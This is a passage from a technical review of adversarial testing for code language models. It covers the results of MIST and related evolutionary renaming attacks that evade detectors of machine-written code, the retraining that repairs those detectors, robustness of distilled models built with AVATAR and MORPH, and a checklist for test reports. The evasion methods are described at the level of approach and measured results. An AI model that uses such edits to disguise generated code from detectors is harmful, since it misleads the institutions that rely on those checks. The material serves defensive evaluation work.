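| Java, unchanged | 96.7% | 97.0% |
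| Python, unchanged | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Java, altered by MIST | 32.5% | 94.4% |
| Python, altered by MIST | 26.0% | 96.9% |

The repair did not reduce accuracy on ordinary code. Overall accuracy does not show whether the detector's errors fall on human-written or machine-written code, but the published precision and recall can be used to calculate this. Before the repair, the detector missed over 93 per cent of the altered machine-written Java functions and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human-written ones. Afterwards it missed fewer than 3 per cent and wrongly flagged about 13 per cent. For altered Python code, the share of human-written code wrongly flagged fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 4. A university checking Java assignments might consider the increase for altered Java code a serious drawback, although the rate for unaltered Java code fell slightly.

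The researchers also tested whether the repair worked against other attacks. They ran the four attacks on half of the test functions to make a separate training set for each attack, and on the other half to make test examples. The detectors generally did best on examples from the attack they had trained on. Those trained on examples from ALERT or CODA did poorly against MOAA and MIST. After training on MIST's examples, GPTSniffer correctly classified 99.3 per cent of MOAA's Python examples and CodeGPTSensor 96.1 per cent.

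This is better evidence than a test with MIST alone, but MOAA also uses NSGA-II and takes its names from CodeT5, so its examples may resemble MIST's. The test examples were all failures of the original detectors, whereas an attacker would search for new failures of the repaired detector. Repeating an attack after retraining can give a much less favourable result, as Zhang and colleagues found with their renaming attack.

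A tester should therefore run the original search again on the repaired model, then a different search with different edits. MIST never inserts dead code, so an attack that does would be a good second search. The repair also needs a control that adds the same number of randomly altered functions to the training data. Without it, the tester can't tell whether evolving the examples made any difference.

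Training on renamed code can make a model more robust even without a search for names that mislead it. In Panichella's study, ChatGPT-3.5 renamed the function and its parameters in each training example, using synonyms or spelling out abbreviations. After CodeBERT trained on both the original and renamed examples for vulnerability detection, the number of test functions for which renaming changed its answer fell from 406 to 245, while its accuracy went from 61.4 to 61.1 per cent. For GraphCodeBERT, the number fell from 399 to 214, and accuracy rose from 61.4 to 62.4 per cent.

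### Compressed models and MORPH

The main subject of Panichella's study is compression. Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. AVATAR, an earlier method, uses an evolutionary algorithm to find a design for the student, and reduces CodeBERT from 499 to 3 megabytes. Panichella measured robustness in prediction flips, the number of test functions for which a model's answer changes after renaming:

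| Model and task | Test functions | Flips, teacher | Flips, AVATAR student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 4,000 | 32 | 172 |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 2,732 | 406 | 449 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 4,000 | 45 | 115 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 2,732 | 399 | 438 |

Panichella describes compressed models as four times less robust, with a 440 per cent increase in flips, but that increase comes from the first row alone. Flips rose by about 156 per cent for GraphCodeBERT on clone detection. On vulnerability detection, they rose by about 11 per cent for CodeBERT and 10 per cent for GraphCodeBERT.

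Panichella then developed MORPH, which also uses an evolutionary algorithm but evolves designs for the student model instead of test programs. Each design includes the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the maximum input length. The renamed functions stay the same throughout the search. MORPH minimises the student's size, its flips and the number of calculations per prediction, and maximises its accuracy. Accuracy has to be a goal because a model that gave every function the same label would have no flips.

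Each search evaluates 5,000 designs. Training one student takes about nine minutes, so training one for every design would take about 750 hours. MORPH instead trains a sample of students and uses the results to fit two statistical models, which predict the accuracy and flips of any other design. The evolutionary search then takes about 3.5 seconds.

For the comparison with MORPH, Panichella also trained new AVATAR students. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then flips, with medians over repeated runs for the students:

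| Model and task | Teacher | AVATAR | MORPH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 96.1 / 32 | 89.6 / 129.5 | 96.4 / 34.5 |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 61.4 / 406 | 59.6 / 444 | 59.6 / 326 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 96.9 / 45 | 88.9 / 123 | 95.0 / 53 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 61.4 / 399 | 59.0 / 423 | 58.8 / 284 |

On average, MORPH's students had 47 per cent fewer flips than AVATAR's. They were about as accurate as AVATAR's at detecting vulnerabilities and 6 to 7 points more accurate at detecting clones. They were about 2 to 3 points less accurate than their teachers in three of the four cases.

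Some of the improvement comes from the training data rather than the search, because MORPH also trains its students on renamed code and AVATAR does not. Without this extra training, MORPH's CodeBERT student had 405 flips on the vulnerability task, so the training accounts for 79 of the 118 flips by which MORPH beat AVATAR. The comparison would have been fairer if AVATAR had been given the same training data.

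The count of flips also includes cases where renaming corrected a wrong answer, so fewer flips do not necessarily mean fewer errors.

Panichella's results do not show whether MORPH's students resist other attacks, because the renamed code used for training and testing came from the same prompt to ChatGPT-3.5. In *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) tested students from MORPH, AVATAR and a third method with attacks that rename identifiers and make other behaviour-preserving changes. In the worst case, a student's performance fell 285 per cent more than its teacher's. If the teacher lost 10 points, for example, such a student would lose 38.5. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a study of energy use in distillation, describes MORPH as the state of the art.

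Awal and colleagues also compared students and teachers on the same programs, and found differences in behaviour of up to 62 per cent that did not show up in their accuracy. Two models can each get 90 of 100 functions right and still disagree on 20 if their errors are on different functions. A team that replaces a tested model with a compressed version should therefore repeat the tests on the new model.

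### What a test report must state

A reader can judge and repeat a test if the report states:

- the model's exact version, its fine-tuning data, its accuracy on unchanged programs, and whether the tester used its label, its probabilities or its weights
- where the starting programs came from, and how many the model first got right
- every permitted edit, the source of any new names, and the rule for labelling programs with flawed code that can't run
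- how many altered programs the tester parsed, compiled, ran or read, and how many apparent failures turned out to be invalid
- the search settings, the number of independent runs, and the total cost in queries, tokens or time, including failed runs
- the result of random testing with the same edits and budget
- the success rate with its numerator, denominator and margin of error, such as 320 of 640, or 50 per cent give or take 4 points
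- the size of the successful edits, and any evidence that they look natural to developers
- for each claimed cause, what happened when the tester undid the edit, used a control edit, and tried the edit on fresh programs and other models
- for each repair, the accuracy for every class before and after, on ordinary programs, on the old failures, and on new failures from both the original search and a different one
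- where to find the altered programs and the model's raw answers
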